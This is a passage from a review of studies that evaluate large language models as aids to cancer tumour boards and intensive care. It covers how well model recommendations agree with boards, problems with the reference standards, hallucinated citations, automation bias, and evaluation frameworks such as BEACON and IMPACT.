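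The stage of the disease matters because it can almost determine the first treatment. In Leshan, the model matched the board for all 22 patients with metastatic cancer and all 38 whose tumours were borderline for surgery. A simple decision tree might have done as well, but the study did not test one. In South Korea, all four models contradicted the board in 17 cases, none of which involved the 31 patients whose tumours surgeons could not remove.

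In the Korean registry, ChatGPT 4o matched the actual treatment in about 28% of early, 39% of intermediate and 24% of advanced cases, which does not support the conclusion that LLMs do well in early cancer and badly in late cancer. These percentages come from the paper's table of patients, but its text gives a different number of patients with early disease.

The definition of a match can change the result even more. In the Mainz study by Buhr and colleagues, the smaller of the two models' recommendations matched the board's in 94% of cases on whether treatment should aim at cure or palliation, but in only 35% on the first-line therapy. Fixed categories can also create disagreement. The South Korean study classified each plan by its first step, so it counted immediate surgery and chemotherapy followed by surgery as a mismatch, even though both aim to remove the tumour.

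Access to guidelines probably helps, though it is hard to say how much. In the bowel cancer study, Gemini's prompt included the full text of American treatment guidelines, while MedGemma relied on its training. Two senior board members who did not know which model had written each recommendation judged 83.7% of Gemini's recommendations safe, compared with about 62% of MedGemma's. The guidelines may explain only part of this gap because the models themselves differ. Konzmann and colleagues cite a closer comparison, in which a chatbot built on Claude-2 scored 89% with guidelines and Claude-2 alone scored 86%.

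In breast cancer, agreement between GPT-4o and the clinicians rose by 20 to 25 percentage points once both had the genomic result. That result often determines whether chemotherapy is worthwhile, so the rise mainly shows that GPT-4o can apply a test result. The lower agreement before the test is a better measure of how it handles uncertainty.

Konzmann and colleagues found that agreement tended to fall as cases became more complex. Agreement reached 94% in breast cancer and 93% in prostate cancer, but was much lower for rare tumours such as sarcoma. The studies differed in models, prompts and scoring, so the reviewers treat this as a trend that still needs to be tested prospectively.

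One prospective, blinded study compared four LLM systems with an Indian molecular tumour board, which chooses treatments based on genetic changes in the tumour. The systems' recommendations matched the board's in 55% to 88% of 80 cases, and more often where the evidence for a treatment was stronger. Between 36% and 49% of the systems' citations were hallucinated, so a board member could not have relied on them to check the advice.

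A frequently quoted result on complex cases comes from *The Role of Artificial Intelligence (ChatGPT-4o) in Supporting Tumor Board Decisions* (2025), which covers 102 patients with various cancers. Two oncologists scored ChatGPT-4o's plans and the board's plans from 1 to 5 according to how far they agreed with each one. The reported kappas of 0.211 and 0.376 compare the two sets of scores. The result is weaker than it looks because two quite different plans could both score 4, so the kappas do not measure how often the plans matched.

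One of those two oncologists scored the board's plan higher in 36 cases and ChatGPT's higher in seven. The other scored the board's plan higher in 34 cases and ChatGPT's higher in 11. Each gave the two plans the same score in more than half the cases. Both oncologists knew which plan came from the board, which may have influenced their scores.

The same model can also give different answers to the same question. The South Korean researchers submitted every case four times. On average, Gemini 3 Pro's later answers differed from its first in 12.8% of cases, and GPT-4o's in 30.2%. When the researchers used each model's most frequent answer instead of its first, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 48.6% to 66.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro overtook GPT-4o. A doctor who asks once gets the first answer, so the most frequent answer is a fair measure of a model's performance only if the hospital's software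 also submits each case several times.

Results for one model are a poor guide to how another will perform. *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* and *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* both found marked differences between models given the same patients. Most of the models in the table are at least a generation old.

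### The board as the right answer

A low match rate counts against a model only if good boards would agree with each other. In *The sarcoma ring trial*, Roohani, Handtke and colleagues (2025) sent the same five cases of soft tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer of tissues such as muscle and fat, to 21 specialist boards in Germany and Austria. In the median case, only a third of the boards recommended the most popular plan. A model that chose that plan would therefore have disagreed with two thirds of the boards.

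Every patient was described as fit and wanting maximum treatment, so frailty and personal preference do not explain the differences. The boards did not seem aware of these differences, and they rated their own internal consensus at 9.5 out of 10 on average. Merging similar plans, for example by ignoring whether radiation came before or after surgery, raised the median agreement only to 47.6%.

Sarcoma is an extreme case because it is rare and varied, but *Lung Multidisciplinary Team Decision-Making Challenges in Perioperative NSCLC* describes similar disagreement between lung cancer boards, especially over tumours that surgeons may not be able to remove completely. As in radiology, a model's score depends partly on whose judgement researchers use as the reference.

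Models and boards also tend to depart from guidelines in the same cases. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* scored the recommendations of both for 30 patients against German guidelines. Both followed the guidelines fully in 17 cases. There was only one case in which the LLM departed seriously from the guidelines while the board followed them fully. This suggests that many mismatches involve cases where the guidelines leave room for judgement, though 30 patients are too few to establish how often.

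Guidelines also change. The bowel cancer study used board decisions from 2022 to 2025 but gave Gemini a single set of guidelines, so an answer that was correct under the newer advice could count as an error. Yang and colleagues handled this better by supplying the guidelines in force when each patient was diagnosed and telling the models when newer drugs had become available in Korea.

Doctors' recommendations are not always a stable reference for judging AI advice, because the same doctors may change them after new test results. In the two Italian groups, the doctors' recommendations before and after the genomic test agreed in only 56% and 63% of cases. In the larger group, they recommended chemotherapy for 58% of patients before the test and 24% after it, while GPT-4o recommended it for 38% before the test. Recommending chemotherapy less often brought GPT-4o closer to the doctors' final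 rate but lowered its score against their initial recommendations. We cannot tell from these totals whether GPT-4o recommended against chemotherapy for the right patients.

The comparison often leaves out patients' wishes. The Korean registry does not record them, and the inputs listed for the four-model study cover age, sex, scans, pathology and blood results, but not preferences or fitness for surgery. If a patient refuses an operation, the board's plan will reflect that, and a model that recommends surgery will appear to have made a medical mistake.

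Finally, concordance cannot show that a model is better than the board. If the Mainz researchers had only compared the models' outputs with the board's original decisions, they would have counted the models' most useful contribution, the reminder about the overlooked CT finding, as a disagreement.

### Agreement and survival

Yang and colleagues examined whether survival in liver cancer was linked to agreement between the actual treatment and ChatGPT 4o's recommendation. Among patients with early disease, the death rate was about 26% lower when the two matched, after statistical adjustment. In advanced disease, it was 65% higher. If these differences were caused by the treatment choices, doctors should follow ChatGPT's advice in early disease and go against it in advanced disease, which seems implausible.

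More likely, matched and unmatched patients were different to begin with. In early disease, the model often recommended surgery, while doctors chose gentler treatment for patients with weak livers, who had a worse outlook whatever the treatment. In advanced disease, the model usually recommended drugs or supportive care, while doctors often treated the tumour directly in patients whose livers worked better and whose cancer had spread less. Cancer had spread beyond the liver in 62% of matched patients and 24% of unmatched ones.

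Yang and colleagues adjusted for such differences in several ways and the pattern remained, but the registry lacks details doctors would have used, such as the tumour's exact position. They too attribute the pattern to differences between patients rather than to the quality of the models' advice. No patient received a treatment because an LLM had recommended it.

AI advice that usually agrees with doctors' choices may still be unsafe. In a 2018 study, IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatment options before generative AI was available, matched the choice of an Indian tumor board in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. The researchers counted a match if Watson listed the board's choice as recommended or worth considering. That same year, the news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations by Watson. IBM later discontinued the product.

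Still, there is a good case for using concordance as a first screen, because it costs little, puts no patient at risk and can rule out a bad model early. For example, a model that never recommends neoadjuvant chemotherapy to candidates for it can be rejected without a clinical trial. Poor concordance is most worrying where guidelines allow only one option, since disagreement there is much harder to excuse as a difference of opinion.

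Concordance is also popular because survival trials would have to be very large. In Mainz, AI advice changed one of 17 decisions, or about 6%. Suppose it changed the same share of decisions in a trial and raised five-year survival among those patients from 50% to 60%, a large benefit. Survival in the whole group would rise by only 0.6 percentage points, and the trial would need roughly 109,000 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

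A trial of decisions could be much smaller than a trial of survival. Researchers could randomly assign cases to tumor boards with or without AI advice, then ask independent specialists to grade the final plans without knowing which boards had used AI. This would test the model and board together, as a hospital intends to use them, but it would not prove that patients live longer.

### The BEACON protocol

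BEACON, a French project run by the Paris public hospital group, tackles several of these problems. TrialX's *Benchmarking Large Language Models Against Tumour Boards for Oncology Treatment Recommendations* describes its design and lists it as recruiting. The project uses 100 invented cases, 20 each for breast, lung, urological, digestive and gynaecological cancers. Two independent tumour boards for each type of cancer and five leading LLMs receive the same information.

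BEACON divides each recommendation into five parts: the aim of treatment, surgery, radiotherapy, drug treatment, and further tests. It scores each part 0, 1 or 2 against the consensus of the two boards. It also uses a table of recommended, acceptable and unsupported options, which the researchers draw up from guidelines and lock before collecting data. The main results will be a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near agreement, and the share of recommendations that could cause serious harm.

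Using two boards lets the researchers measure human disagreement, and the locked table keeps the answers the same when guidelines change. A model can also get credit for an acceptable option that neither board chose. The separate measure of harm should identify a model that usually agrees with the boards but gives dangerous advice when it disagrees.

Two boards are a small sample, however. If the two lung boards agreed on 14 of their 20 cases, their true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. BEACON also excludes ambiguous cases and questions that current guidelines cannot resolve, which are often why a doctor refers a patient to a board. Each case includes tumour stage, biomarkers, fitness and other illnesses, but not the patient's preferences. Because the patients are invented, BEACON cannot measure outcomes.

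### Simulated boards and agents with tools

In most concordance studies, one model gives one answer, but tumor boards reach decisions by discussion. *OpenTumorBoard* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 219 recorded board meetings on YouTube, covering 611 patients. In one case, the board considered giving more radiation to the area where a patient's prostate had been removed. It chose monitoring instead after the radiation oncologist pointed out that the area had already received 71.8 gray, a substantial dose.

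In the harder of two tasks, a model received the case summary and slides, simulated the whole board discussion and reached a conclusion. Another LLM compared that conclusion with the real board's and scored it from 1 to 5. The best of 14 models averaged 2.78. In the easier task, models answered individual questions that specialists had faced in the board's meetings. The best model averaged 3.43. Across nine models, the share of answers with critical errors ranged from 5.6% to 43.5%.

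Three doctors checked a sample of the reference conclusions and rated all of them highly. These ratings support the accuracy of the transcripts and summaries, but they do not show that each board's conclusion was the only acceptable one. Boards that publish their meetings may also choose unusually instructive cases.

AI agents can look up evidence before they answer. *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Almeida, Borges and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI systems on 72 real patients from a clinic in Curitiba, Brazil, 18 at each of four cancer stages. The simplest system was a single LLM without tools. Others could search the web or medical journals, and the most complex created its own team of specialised agents and passed their work to a fact-checker.

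The researchers scored each answer against a checklist instead of counting matches. There were 1,147 checklist items across all the cases, and each item could add or subtract up to 10 points. Suppose a case has three desirable items worth 10, 6 and 4 points, and a penalty of 8 for recommending unnecessary chemotherapy. An answer that includes the first two items but also recommends the chemotherapy scores (10 + 6 − 8)/20 = 0.40. Unlike simple concordance, this method gives credit for a partly correct plan and penalises a harmful one.

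Claude Opus 4.8 with the self-organised team achieved the best result, 0.594. Tools and extra agents did not consistently help, and they made some models perform worse. Searching adds more chances for error, because an agent has to find the right study, judge whether it applies to the patient and combine it with the rest of the case.

The checklists are not fully independent of the models, because Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote them and was also one of the models tested. It was given the decisions of the patients' own doctors and had access to guidelines and published research, so the checklists did not rest on the doctors' choices alone. But a reasonable treatment that neither the doctors nor Gemini had proposed could still lose points.

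An oncologist who reviewed answers from one of the best systems found wrong and missing recommendations, poor justifications, faulty citations, outdated claims and overconfidence. In the South Korean study, the models' explanations were equally polished whether their recommendations were right or wrong, and the researchers advise checking each fact against the original reports.

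## How do oncologists and tumour boards review AI advice?

More people are normally involved in a cancer treatment recommendation than in an X-ray report. Somebody prepares the case, a tumour board discusses it, an oncologist sees the patient, the patient consents, and a pharmacist verifies any drug order. But several of these people rely on a summary rather than the full record, so a mistake in the summary can go unnoticed at all five steps. Published studies mostly cover case preparation and the tumour board's discussion. No experiment appears to have planted errors in AI treatment advice to measure how many a tumour board would catch.

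### Five checks

A hypothetical patient has tonsil cancer, and the scan report describes cancer in lymph nodes on both sides of the neck. An LLM writes a case summary that mentions the nodes on only one side, which makes the stage wrong, and leaves out the patient's hearing loss. A second LLM reads the summary and recommends radiation to that side of the neck together with cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug that can damage hearing and the kidneys.

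The doctor who prepares the case could catch both errors by comparing the summary with the scan report and clinic letters. At the board, a radiologist showing the scan will probably notice the other nodes, but nobody will mention the hearing loss unless someone in the room has met the patient. The oncologist may discover it when taking a history, or the patient may mention it when told that cisplatin can damage hearing, though few patients could tell that their stage was wrong. The pharmacist checks the dose, drug interactions and recent blood results, but is unlikely to catch either error, because blood results would reveal kidney disease but not hearing loss, and the cisplatin dose is the same for either stage.

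| Check | Can catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Case preparation | Statements that contradict the record, missing tests | Anything the preparer does not look up |
| Board discussion | Misread scans or pathology, if a specialist shows the originals | Facts missing from the summary |
| Treating oncologist | Frailty, other illnesses, earlier treatment | A plausible stage copied from the board's note |
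| Patient's consent | Wrong history, treatment the patient does not want | Wrong stage, a better option that nobody mentioned |
| Pharmacy | Wrong dose, interactions, poor kidney function | The wrong treatment at the right dose |

The table shows what each check could catch in principle, but hospitals carry out the checks differently. Most of the pharmacy's checks don't apply to surgery or radiation. Radiation has its own safeguard, because a radiation oncologist outlines the target on a scan and gets another chance to see the nodes.

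### Errors in the case summary

LLMs seem particularly weak at staging. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer, which starts behind the nose. The models scored 56.8 to 94.7 out of 100 for the quality of their diagnostic decisions, but only 8.9 to 56.0 for their staging decisions.

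GPT-5.1 scored 90.0 for finding and using the relevant evidence in the staging cases and 54.2 for the resulting decisions. It often had the right facts but assigned the wrong stage. Reviewers therefore have to work out the stage again, because they would miss many of these errors if they only checked that each finding in a summary appears in the record.

ChatGPT 5.0 and a hospital's specialists agreed on the stage of gynaecological cancer in 77.0% of 599 cases, according to a review by Bakir, Al Masri and colleagues (2026), *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*. The model received written case summaries, not the scans or tissue samples, so it could not correct mistakes in the summaries.

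The clinician's phrasing of the question also affects the model's advice. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a focused question with a broad one, decision quality fell in all 30 models. Detailed, checklist-like prompts improved decisions but led to more unsupported statements and breaches of safety requirements.

Omissions are harder to measure. *Demo* (Blondeel, Preston and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system that writes patient summaries for molecular tumour boards. The system was tested on 71 patients, using the clinicians' own summaries as the reference standard. Its summaries contained 94% of the most important facts at least in part, and scored 0.84 out of 1 on a stricter count. *Demo* also cites an earlier study in which board presentations often covered patients' other illnesses poorly. If the clinician and the AI both left out the hearing loss, the test would not count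 it as an omission.

Reviewers who searched the record itself found more. In *OmitEHR* (2026), software suggested ten possible omissions for each of 25 LLM-written summaries of hospital stays, and two clinicians judged the suggestions independently. In 24 of the 25 summaries, both clinicians confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission. The summaries were not specifically of cancer cases, but the method could suit case preparation, since checking ten suggestions takes far less time than rereading a record. Both clinicians confirmed only 28% of the suggestions, so using the method would take some patience.

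*ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* recommends a simpler remedy, a registration form with mandatory fields. An empty field marked "hearing" is much easier to notice than a missing sentence.

### Boards that saw the advice

The Mainz head and neck board comes closest to real use. After the board made its own decision, each member separately rated the advice from two models. Members considered the first model's advice potentially hazardous in 27% of their ratings and thought it could improve the decision in 30%. For the second model, the figures were 17% and 23%.

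Some of the hazards arose because the models did not use facts they had been given. Buhr and colleagues report that the models sometimes ignored earlier radiotherapy, which can limit how much more radiation a patient can safely receive. One model also mentioned or insisted on a PET-CT scan for 13 of the 17 patients, while the board recommended one for a single patient. An unnecessary scan can seem cautious, but it can delay treatment, and a reviewer looking for dangerous drugs or operations may miss it.

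The board noticed many errors, but the study does not report what share it caught because no independent panel established how many there were. Preparing a case took about 15 minutes, including running both models, and discussing the advice took a few minutes more. One model's responses had a median length of 256 words despite a limit of 100, compared with 20 words for the board's own recommendations.

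A larger study in Hyderabad, India, suggests there may be more to gain from AI advice. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* describes 106 cases that ChatGPT and a board assessed in parallel. Cases where the two partly agreed but ChatGPT's recommendation was preferable made up 19.8% of the total, and those where the board's was preferable made up 13.2%. Because ChatGPT and the board worked separately, the study cannot show whether the board would have adopted the better suggestions and rejected the worse ones.

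*Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards* (Berman, 2025) proposes involving clinicians both before and after the LLM answers. Software would turn information from a preparatory meeting into questions, which clinicians would refine. The LLM would then search the medical literature and recommend a treatment for the board to review.

Berman tested parts of this on past cases from Tübingen, Germany. With automatic questions, 32% of the answers matched the board's recommendation and another 16% were plausible alternatives. With questions written by a clinician, 25% matched and another 38% were plausible alternatives, so fewer answers matched but more were usable. The test was small, and the model is now very old. The automatic questions contained only the type of cancer and one mutation, so the model could not have allowed for a patient's kidney function or earlier treatment.

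*Leveraging Large Language Models for Decision Support in Personalized Oncology*, a 2023 experiment by Benary, Wang and colleagues, is mainly of historical interest. Four LLMs and one expert physician suggested treatments for ten fictional patients. Members of a molecular tumour board in Berlin then compared the suggestions without being told their source, and preferred the physician's in 37 of 43 answers.

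The members could usually guess which suggestions came from AI, often because the supporting evidence was poor, so the preference may partly reflect distrust of AI. They still found two useful options that only the LLMs had suggested, including hormone-blocking treatment for a salivary gland cancer.

### What a reviewer needs to see

To check a recommendation without redoing all the work, a reviewer needs the patient facts the model used, the source of each claim, the guideline version, and the rejected alternatives.

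In the invented case, the patient facts would help the oncologist most. If the recommendation began "nodes on one side, kidney function normal, hearing not recorded", the oncologist could spot both problems in seconds.

The guideline version matters because a model may rely on what it learned in training. The Mainz models were told to follow the German guideline but were not given its text, so their references to it reflected only their training, which might be out of date.

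If a model lists the treatments it rejected, reviewers can see whether it ruled out surgery or never assessed it. The model's stated reason may not be what produced its recommendation, but a surgeon can still judge whether the reason is a good one.

### Do the citations support the claims?

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits the intended use. Some models now invent fewer sources. In the Berlin experiment, 27 of the 85 clinical trial numbers that ChatGPT supplied did not exist, compared with one of 17 from its next version. But in Berman's test, 17% of the references were invented, and half of the answers cited no article that mentioned the patient's mutation.

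An LLM may cite a real source that does not support its claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines to 14 LLMs and told them to support every claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 supplied genuine quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but they fully supported only 37.1%, compared with 75.6% for GPT-5.4.

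Claude's figure was low mainly because it quoted too little of the guidelines, not because most of its claims were wrong. A search of the same guideline sections for better quotations raised the figure to 85.1%. For a busy reviewer the effect is similar, because they still have to look up the missing part.

Results depend heavily on the task and on how strict the judges are. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which used unsolved research questions, an LLM judge rated 41.2% of DeepSeek-V4's citations to real papers as fully supporting the claim, 45.8% as partly supporting it and 13.1% as not supporting it. The judge read only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed support in the full papers.

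The one cancer study among these tests has much better figures. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, Ekenci and Altan (2026) checked answers to 61 questions of the kind patients ask. In August 2026, 86.4% of the sources fully supported the claims and 2.6% did not support them. However, general patient information is easier to source than advice on a difficult case. The answers also still oversimplified staging.

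*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) estimates that checking a reference takes two to five minutes when it gives only an author and a year. At that rate, five references would take 10 to 25 minutes, far longer than the Mainz board spent discussing the advice of both models, so somebody would have to check them before the meeting.

Even perfect citations would not have helped the patient with tonsil cancer. A guideline passage on cancer in one side of the neck can fully support treating only that side, but that passage does not apply to this patient.

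### Does a group catch more errors?

A tumour board is more likely than one doctor to notice an error in AI advice if several members are able to recognise it. Suppose eight members each have a 20% chance of noticing the error, independently. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. If only the pathologist has the knowledge to recognise the error, the chance is 20%, and if the necessary fact is missing from the summary and nobody on the board has met the patient, it is close to zero. A member who notices the error also has to speak up for the board to correct it.

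A group could also spread automation bias. If the chair reads out the AI's recommendation first, everyone starts from the same suggestion, and each member may take the others' agreement as independent confirmation. No direct evidence shows which effect is stronger.

Indirect evidence gives some reason to worry that tumour boards will rely too much on AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, people relied more on AI under time pressure and less if they had more professional experience. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, adds that users defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. Tumour boards have experienced members, but they also have full agendas, and the advice they review is hard to verify.

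Deciding before seeing the AI advice, as the Mainz board did, is a sensible precaution, but Buhr and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may then be reluctant to reconsider a decision they have just made. Researchers could test both orders safely by giving boards past cases with planted errors in the AI advice.

### Physicians given wrong advice

The closest evidence comes from doctors making diagnoses. In the trial of 44 AI-trained physicians mentioned earlier, planted errors in an LLM's advice made their reasoning less accurate. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that the physicians worked through six fictional cases and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. The effect on physicians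 who read the wrong advice may have been larger than the average, since the others did not see it.

Two other studies are more encouraging. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of an LLM's responses. Cardiologists overseeing the model usually caught the hallucinations, and there were fewer errors overall. However, the 6.5% is based on the cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any hallucinations they missed.

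In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 drafts found one invented statement, that staff had applied a splint and a dressing. Five of six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. Experience also helped in the mammography experiment but did not prevent errors.

A doctor can check the record to catch a factual error, such as a mention of a splint that nobody applied. But poor treatment advice may contain no false statements, so these results probably overstate how well oncologists would catch it.

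### What ESMO and ASCO advise

The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) published its first guidance on LLMs in October 2025. *ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* (2025) distinguishes tools for patients, tools for clinicians and systems that run in the background, and warns against unsupervised or unvalidated use. According to NCT Dresden's summary, *Safe use of large language models in oncology*, the guidance requires formal validation, openness about limitations and explicit human accountability for clinicians' tools. Making someone accountable for a decision does not make errors easier to find.

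Miriam Koopman, who co-wrote the guidance, warns in ESMO Daily Reporter's *Harnessing Large Language Models in oncology* that gaps in a patient's record can lead a model to invent clinical details. An incomplete summary can therefore lead to false details in the model's output as well as missing ones.

The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) set out general principles for AI in 2024, including transparency, equity and accountability, and emphasised training, according to Healio's *ASCO principles designed to guide development, 'responsible use' of AI in oncology* (2024). Its own software, the ASCO Guidelines Assistant, shows more concretely what it expects from clinicians. The assistant answers only from the society's guidelines and finds the relevant passage. The clinician then reads the original and considers whether it applies to the patient, as The ASCO Post's *ASCO and AI in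 Oncology* explains. Clinicians can easily check the source, but they still have to get the patient's cancer stage and other illnesses right.

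## How is generative AI tested for intensive care?

Intensive care staff could use generative AI to summarise records, suggest diagnoses, advise on discharge or treatment, and interpret the data that bedside monitors collect continuously. Researchers have tested the first three uses, mostly on past records or simulated cases. There appears to be no published test of generative AI for continuous monitoring of current intensive care patients. The closest is a test of a sepsis alarm system in two emergency departments, which used an LLM to help assess uncertain cases and did not show its alarms to staff.

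| Use | Most realistic published test | Did the output reach the treating team? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising records | Simulated ward rounds, past notes | No |
| Suggesting diagnoses | Past admissions | No |
| Advising on discharge | 398 patients enrolled as they were treated | No |
| Advising on treatment | Past records, graded with hindsight | No |
| Interpreting monitored data | None in intensive care | No |

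### The IMPACT framework

Scores that count shared words are even less useful in intensive care than in radiology, because the timing of an action can matter as much as the action. Suppose the right advice for a patient with a severe allergic reaction is "Give adrenaline now, recheck potassium in six hours," and a model writes "Recheck potassium now, give adrenaline in six hours." The patient could die from the delay, but ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, would give the model a perfect score because both sentences contain the same eight words.

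Yeh and colleagues developed the IMPACT framework partly because existing metrics don't account for urgency. They also distrust exam results, citing evidence that LLMs score 84–90% on American medical licensing exams but only 45–69% on tests based on clinical practice.

A group at National Taiwan University Hospital began drafting the framework in November 2024, borrowing from older checklists for judging health information. After a symposium in Taiwan, 58 panellists from 12 countries and regions reviewed the draft, and 42 of them voted on it in December 2025. An item stayed if at least 70% of voters called it necessary and at least 80% called it relevant. The panel expressed the first test as a content validity ratio:

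CVR = (n − N/2)/(N/2)

Here n is the number of voters who called the item necessary, and N is the total number of voters. With 42 voters, an item needed 30 votes, a ratio of (30 − 21)/21 = 0.43. All six domains passed, as did 21 of the 24 narrower items within them. "Next-step planning" failed by one vote. "Alternative options" got 27 votes, and the steering committee dropped it because it overlapped with other items. Its removal is unfortunate because a reviewer can check a list of rejected options.

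The table applies the six domains to the invented pneumonia patient, whose summary left out the extra sedation during the night.

| Domain | What graders look for | Question about the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | Clear goals, relevance to the patient, evidence, consistency | Does the summary help the team decide about weaning? |
| Mastery | Sound reasoning, openness about uncertainty, ethics | Does it admit that one night's trend may not last? |
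| Precision | Accurate, current, specific and unbiased content | Are the ventilator settings right? |
| Applicability | Steps that are feasible for this patient and unit | Could staff start weaning this morning? |
| Comprehensiveness | All relevant organ systems, benefits and harms, the patient's wishes | Does it mention the sedation? |
| Timeliness | Urgent problems, order of actions, times for reassessment | Does it put the sedation ahead of the unchanged antibiotics? |

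Timeliness is the domain most clearly specific to intensive care. Graders check whether the text identifies what needs immediate attention, ranks actions by importance and risk, and adjusts the time of the next assessment as the patient's condition changes. They do not check whether the text arrived in time, so a summary that correctly ranks last night's problems could score well the next morning even if the patient has since deteriorated.

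The vote reflects what experts value, but Yeh and colleagues have not yet shown that high-scoring text improves patient outcomes. Of the 42 voters, 25 were from Taiwan, and few panellists came from poorer health systems.

The scoring seems repeatable. In a separate study that the group has submitted for publication, eight clinicians scored LLM reports on intensive care cases with an intraclass correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. An automated grader, the LLM o3-mini, agreed with the clinicians even more closely, at 0.98. Automated grading would make large tests inexpensive, but a grader can agree closely with clinicians overall and still miss the rare dangerous report.

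### The critical care consensus

IMPACT is used to grade a piece of text, while *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* (Cecconi, Greco and colleagues, 2025) is about how the whole field should produce its evidence. It covers all AI in critical care. Its 22 experts reached consensus by discussion, without formal votes or grading of evidence.

There are calls for AI research to meet the standards of other medical research, with trials registered in advance, prospective validation in varied intensive care populations, and standard benchmarks. A model also has to work in other hospitals and in later years. According to a table in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026), more than 95% of studies are still retrospective.

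Cecconi and colleagues also call for research on how clinicians and AI work together. They distinguish augmentation, where a clinician does better with AI than without it, from synergy, where the two together do better than either alone, and propose starting with augmentation. The GPT-4 trial described earlier found slight augmentation at best and no synergy, because the model alone did better than physicians using it.

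The consensus calls for rigorous evaluation before clinical use and continuous surveillance afterward, but warns against "rigid pre-market restrictions". It sets no minimum accuracy or warning time, so a hospital has to decide how much evidence is enough before using a tool on its first patient.

### Notes from the ward round

The error rates given earlier for LLM notes on simulated rounds combine two models whose results differed widely. Verma and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet omitted 21.6% of the clinical facts, while its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, omitted 9.3%. Accuracy rose from 69% to 80%.

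The newer model's notes were also twice as long, averaging 1,094 words instead of 535. Commission errors rose from 1.3% to 3.9%, although with five cases this could be chance. Doctors using the newer model would have fewer omissions to catch, but twice as much text to check and possibly more invented statements to find.

Most errors were in the plan for the day. One note left out an instruction to repeat a blood test at 2 pm, and another said that no transfusion was needed, although nobody had discussed one. The raters thought nearly all the errors could cause little or no harm.

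The reference standard was the transcript of the round, so in the invented case the test would count the missing sedation as an omission only if someone had mentioned sedation during the round. One of the five cases was also used to develop the prompt, which probably made the results slightly better than they would be on new cases.

In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework*, Han, Barnes and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o mini to summarise 50 real notes from a children's cardiac intensive care unit. Physicians and parents differed markedly over how helpful the summaries were. The study was about explaining notes to families, so it does not show whether a doctor could rely on such a summary before a ward round.

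### Diagnoses on admission

In *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-4)*, Singh, Bohra and colleagues (2026) pasted the admission notes of 120 intensive care patients into ChatGPT-4. Reviewers worked out the true diagnosis from each patient's later records. ChatGPT-4 was right in 85.0% of cases and the physicians in 88.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model's accuracy depended partly on the work of physicians, who had already examined the patients and decided what to write down.

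Agreement between the model and the physicians was only moderate (kappa 0.57), so Singh and colleagues suggest that combining them might improve accuracy. The published figures are consistent with both being right in 98 cases, only the physicians in eight, only ChatGPT-4 in four, and neither in ten. With that split, a team that always chose the better answer would be right in 91.7% of cases, about three percentage points more than the physicians alone, while a team that always chose the worse answer would be right in 81.7%.

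A later study of newer models found much lower accuracy. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the records of 184 patients in Shenzhen, China. Three senior intensive care doctors set the reference diagnoses without seeing the models' answers.

| Model | First 24 hours of data | Whole stay |
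|---|---|---|
| Qiyuan 3.0.1 (specialised for critical care) | 68.5% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.7% | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68.5% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.2% | 51.6% |

None of the models did better with the whole record than with the first day's data. The declines could be due to chance, and the reference diagnosis could change between the two stages. Qiyuan is a specialised version of Qwen3-32B, so comparing the two gives some idea of what specialised training adds. The gain was uneven, and in sepsis, the most common condition, Qiyuan scored 43.6%, below Qwen's 53.8%.

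These results don't show that GPT-5.1 is worse than the much older ChatGPT-4, because the patients and the scoring differed. Zheng and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched a specific diagnostic code or if reviewers agreed that it meant the same thing. Of GPT-5.1's 109 correct answers, 78 depended on the reviewers' agreement. By exact matches alone, it would have been right in 31 of 184 cases, or 17%. The researchers report that the models ranked the same when only exact matches counted, but their counts would move GPT-5.1 from second place to last.

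The study also excluded patients who died or left within 24 hours and those whose diagnosis remained disputed. Clinicians would often want a second opinion most in these cases.

### Who can leave intensive care

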